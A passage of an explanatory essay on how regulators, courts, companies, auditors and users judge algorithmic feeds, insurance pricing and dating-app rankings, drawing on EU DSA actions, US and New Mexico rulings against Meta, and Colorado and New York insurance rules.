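Dittmer welcomes the case but shares the law firm's complaint about unclear standards. Because the DSA relies on platforms' own risk reports, regulators must prove that a company did too little without first having defined what would be enough. Dittmer would set binding design standards and make companies prove that they meet them.

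All the findings on feeds are still preliminary. The companies can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. Its newest step against Meta, on December 3, concerns scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### An American verdict and a settlement

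In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. Negreiro and Anaç call this the first such verdict against major social media companies. TikTok had settled before the trial. A judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. 650 KENI's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both companies were appealing.

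In a negligence case, jurors decide whether a company took reasonable care and whether its failure to do so contributed to one person's injury. They can learn far more about that person than a researcher learns about a survey respondent. But they can't observe how she would have fared if she had grown up with a different feed, and their verdict doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications or infinite scroll.

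Most states that sued Meta never got a verdict. On August 26, 2026, less than ten days into another trial, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, admitting no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta will pay $12 billion, limit teenagers' use at night, hide like counts from them by default and let them switch to a chronological feed. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable obligations, Meta will owe roughly $5 billion more and tighten its time limits.

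The chronological option will probably change little, since most people never use the controls that platforms offer. It's also crude, because the chronological feeds in Meta's 2020 experiment contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says the settlement was "not perfect" but included many protections the group had fought for. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) is much more critical. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, bars many proposed state laws on social media. A state can get similar terms by settling with a company, but the young people who will live with those terms have no chance to challenge them.

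Keller also examines TikTok's separate settlement with Alabama, which contains weaker commitments than Meta's. TikTok pays the state $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Alabama is therefore a poor judge of whether the terms are good enough, because it has a large financial interest in other states accepting them.

### Europe's ban on pricing by sex

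In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception in EU law that had let countries allow different insurance premiums for men and women if accurate data showed that their risks differed. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats had challenged the exception. Without deciding whether anyone's statistics were right, the court reasoned that the EU had committed itself to equal treatment in insurance and that an exception with no end date worked against this goal.

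Since December 21, 2012, insurers in the EU have had to ignore sex when they set premiums and benefits in new individual contracts. If the fictional retirees Tom and Jane bought their pensions from an EU insurer today, they would get the same monthly amount, so Tom would in effect help pay for Jane's longer retirement.

An outsider can check compliance with this rule by getting two quotes, one for a man and one for an otherwise identical woman. But the rule covers only sex itself. The Commission's guidelines let car insurers keep charging more for powerful engines, even though men drive more of them, if engine size is a risk factor in its own right. Lindholm and colleagues treat diabetes similarly. But if an insurer only deletes sex from its model, which produces what they call the unawareness price, engine size can still act partly as a proxy for sex.

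### Colorado's law without a test

Colorado also tried to cover proxies, in a 2021 law that prohibits insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Discrimination is unfair if a group does disproportionately worse and the difference "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice." This test reads like a compromise between equal premiums and actuarial fairness, but applying it requires knowing how much correlation is reasonable.

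The legislature left that to the state's insurance regulator. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* took effect on October 15, 2025, and gave car and health insurers the duties that life insurers have had since 2023. A company that uses outside data, such as credit scores or driving records from an app, must list its data sources and models, have its board oversee them, and explain how it handles complaints. Every year it files a report of at most ten pages, which an officer signs and the public can't read. The regulation covers only racial discrimination, although the law covers much more.

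Insurers must also correct any unfair discrimination that they detect through tests "established by the Division." The Division has not established any tests, though it published a draft in September 2023. *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, found no update two years later. The firm warns that inferring race from names and addresses would introduce a lot of error into a test. The warning is fair, given the errors in the North Carolina voter data, but it's a reason to improve the test or collect better data.

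In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance let life insurers leave test results out of their 2024 and 2025 reports but said it would expect results in later ones. The Division dropped that deadline in June 2026. The waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The law's ban on unfair discrimination still applies, but five years after the law passed, an insurer can file a complete report without comparing what Black and White customers pay.

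Debevoise also describes two requirements that Colorado dropped from its draft of the wider regulation. Insurers would have had to document a check of their data for bias and give customers a clear explanation of how outside data had led to a decision against them. The final version requires only that insurers give customers enough information to "take meaningful action."

### New York's guidance and the EU's AI Act

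New York asks for more, though in guidance rather than a new law. In July 2024 the state's Department of Financial Services told insurers how to examine outside data and AI systems before using them to set prices or accept customers. The insurer checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, the insurer looks for a legitimate explanation. Even if it finds one, it must search for a less discriminatory way to meet the same business need. Legal Aid DC wants the District of Columbia's regulator to require the same kind of search.

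A customer who is refused or charged more is also entitled to details about all the information behind the decision. Someone like the driver from Waukegan could learn from these what had counted against him, but not whether the insurer's prices were worse for one race than another. Only the insurer's own tests would show that, and the guidance sets no numerical threshold for passing them.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data and provide for human oversight, and insurers that use the systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Developers certify their own compliance and don't need approval from an outside body. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the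 Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

### Children suggested to adults in New Mexico

Hardly anyone thinks software should introduce children to adults who want to abuse them, though people disagree about credit scores and infinite scroll. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, partly over such introductions. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta's platforms recommended vulnerable children's accounts to sexual predators when the algorithms predicted that this would lead to engagement.

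Much of the evidence came from Meta. In a June 2019 test, its staff found that users who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts, and that 26% of the people recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote in an internal chat that "People You May Know," the friend-suggestion feature, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that violated Meta's rules. Arturo Béjar, a former director of engineering at Meta, told the court that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests," whatever those interests are.

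The 26% doesn't show how much the algorithm responded to predatory behavior, because the judgment gives no figure for other adults. Both documents are several years old, and Instagram now limits who can contact teenagers. People can still object to the recommendations without a comparison group. Reciprocal recommendation would not have prevented them, because it multiplies the two people's chances of accepting each other, and the pair gets a high score if a lonely 14-year-old is likely to follow back anyone who shows an interest.

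The New Mexico Department of Justice sued Meta over the design of its products because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In the first of the case's two parts, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about risks to young people. It counted 75,000 violations, based on how many minors had used the platform without proper information or would have stayed away if they had known, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

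In the second part, on August 6, 2026, the judge held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. He had to find that Meta contributed substantially to the harm, and IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that the many other causes of teenagers' distress were no defense. His findings include an expert's estimate that 1 in 10 of the state's children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health problem because of social media. The expert based this on published research and a survey, adjusting the survey results for other influences. The estimate covers all social media, not only Meta's, and is weaker evidence about causes than a randomized experiment would be.

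The judge ordered warnings, restrictions on chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The limit averages three hours a day, and Negreiro and Anaç call use above that level excessive. But the judge ordered no changes to Meta's recommendations. The order, quoted in rawveg's *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (2026), grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms."

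The judge's reasons were largely unrelated to the evidence of harm. He wrote that other platforms also use infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. News From The States reports that he also repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as limits on what he could order. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new safeguards. Meta has said it will appeal.

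ABC News' *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (2026) reports the European Commission's preliminary finding, in July 2026, that TikTok had failed to protect children's privacy by letting adults view their accounts.

### A dating app that asked for a ruling

Breeze, a Dutch dating app, brought its own algorithm to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The algorithm predicted matches from users' past choices, and the company suspected that it was showing people with dark skin or a non-Dutch background less often. In September 2023 the institute ruled that Breeze was both allowed and obliged to adjust the algorithm to prevent this.

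Dutch equal treatment law applies to businesses that offer a service, so it covers the app's ranking but leaves users free to turn down anyone. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because people hidden by the ranking can object to the company's behavior without claiming that other users were obliged to date them.

The ruling is weaker as evidence of what the algorithm did, because the institute relied on Breeze's own account of its system. The institute's opinions aren't binding, and it left Breeze to work out the correction. A company that suspected the same thing but preferred not to know could have kept quiet.

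### What each judge can see and decide

| | Access | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Complete | High on the software, uneven on its effects | Low | Weak for people who aren't their customers |
| Users | Their own screens and bills | High on their own wishes | High | Strong for choices that affect only themselves |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract or law provides | High on measurement | Depends on who hires them | Comes from whoever sets the standard |
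| Independent researchers | Public data, volunteers, some company data | High | Usually high | No mandate to set standards |
| Regulators | Any records they can compel | Uneven | Fairly high, but open to pressure | Comes from the legislature |
| Courts | Whatever the two sides bring out | Depends on expert witnesses | High | Strong for applying the law, weaker for changing it |
| Legislatures | Hearings, with little raw data | Low on technical detail | Open to lobbying | Strongest for deciding who pays |
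| Citizens' panels | Whatever the organizers provide | Ordinary people with time to learn | Depends on the organizers | Depends on who takes part and who must listen |

Companies are often good at finding problems in their own systems, but the information they publish is less useful. Meta's 2019 test was useful research, but it came before a court only because of a lawsuit. An expert told the New Mexico court that Meta's public reports on harmful content assess the company's "own compliance with its own ability to detect problems," not how often teenagers run into such content.

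An audit's value depends on who hires the auditor and who can read the results. In Washington, ORCAA worked for the regulator, which published the averages. Under Meta's settlement, Meta and a committee of attorneys general have to agree on the auditor, who can see raw data and question staff. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any "material weakness," but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the states to have to keep the reports confidential. The auditor will check only whether Meta carries out the settlement, and a feed could meet every term and still be bad for the teenagers who use it.

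Independent researchers publish their methods, so others can catch their mistakes, as Bagchi and colleagues did with the Facebook experiments. But independent researchers have limited access to companies' data. The DSA gives approved researchers the right to request internal data about systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Two months later the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Better access would let researchers measure a racial gap in premiums more accurately, but they have no democratic mandate to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

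Regulators can get records that no researcher could, and Washington's car insurance study would have been impossible without that power. They are less willing to say what the results mean. Washington's regulator set no limit on the racial gap, and Colorado's hasn't adopted a test. This caution may be justified, because any limit determines how much some drivers pay for others, and officials can reasonably think an elected body should decide that.

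Elected bodies have avoided the question too. Colorado's legislature left it to others by using the word "reasonable," and lawmakers debating credit scores favored exceptions for illness and divorce over deciding who should make up the lost premiums. Courts must decide the cases brought before them, which can be an advantage. But in the Test-Achats case, judges struck down an exception that elected governments had agreed on, and the people who paid more as a result couldn't vote to change the decision.

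A citizens' panel could help where officials are reluctant to choose a number. Its members could hear from drivers with poor credit, drivers with good credit and insurers, and then recommend how large a gap to tolerate. None of the decisions described here came from such a panel. Meta convened one in 2022 on bullying in virtual reality, but the company picked the topic and was free to ignore the panel's recommendations. A panel needs a regulator or legislature that has promised to adopt its recommendation or explain publicly why not.

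### The case for users and markets

A regulator has to write one rule for millions of people who want different things, whereas each person has some idea of whether last night's hour on TikTok was worth it. People who dislike a feed can leave, and a company that loses enough of them has to respond. Insurers' surcharges for bad credit differ so much that a driver with poor credit might save more by switching than by waiting for a new law. Competitors can also try things that no official would think to require, such as a feed with nineteen sliders.

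Public control also carries a danger, because a government that can make a platform recommend fewer videos about sadness could later make it recommend fewer about a strike. Some users leave a company that misjudges them, but they can't escape a badly written law by switching apps, because it binds every company. The constitutional limits that frustrated New Mexico's attorney general also protect people from officials with worse motives, so Keller's objection to private settlements matters even to someone who likes their terms.

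This argument is strong for adults choosing between services they understand, but much weaker when the person choosing isn't the one who gets hurt. The predator on Instagram was getting what he wanted, and so is a dating app user who never sees a Black person's profile. Switching is also harder than it sounds. A teenager can't take her friends with her to another app, and drivers have to get liability cover from some insurer. Insurers that use price optimization charge more to the customers who rarely compare quotes.

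### The case for public authority

Competition can also stop a company from doing what its managers think is right. Suppose two platforms each earn $100 million a year. If one drops infinite scroll alone, it loses $30 million, mostly to the other. If both drop it, they lose $5 million each. Both might accept the smaller loss for the sake of their users, but neither can secure that outcome by acting first.

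The cases contain two signs that this problem is real. The New Mexico judge declined to restrict Meta's features because its competitors would have kept theirs, and Meta agreed to stricter limits on teenagers only if its main rivals accept similar ones. Meta has another motive, since it would like its rivals to carry the same burdens. But a law that applies to every platform would remove the competitive disadvantage without making one company pay states to recruit the others.

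Insurance has the same difficulty, because an insurer that adopts solidarity on its own will lose its low-cost customers. Customers therefore can't get solidarity by shopping around, even if most of them want it. The European ban on pricing by sex works because it binds every insurer.

Public authorities can also compel evidence, and people can vote out the politicians behind them, but not the engineers at X who set the reply weight. Even so, the record so far gives little reason to expect much from a law that leaves its main question open. European officials have spent more than two and a half years investigating TikTok without a final decision, and Colorado's insurers are still waiting for their test.

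Each body should do the part it can do. A legislature should decide which differences in premiums are acceptable and who pays for the exceptions, because every choice moves money from some customers to others. Regulators should then set the test before they see the results, and publish each company's figures so that researchers can repeat the work. Public rules should come first for children and for anyone a system exposes to other people's choices, as they did for Breeze.

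Lawmakers have good reason not to decide which opinions adults see in their feeds. They could still require a large platform to ask a random sample of its users which posts they wanted, compare the answers with what its ranking promoted, and publish the difference. Users deciding whether to stay on the platform would then have better information than their own feeds show them.
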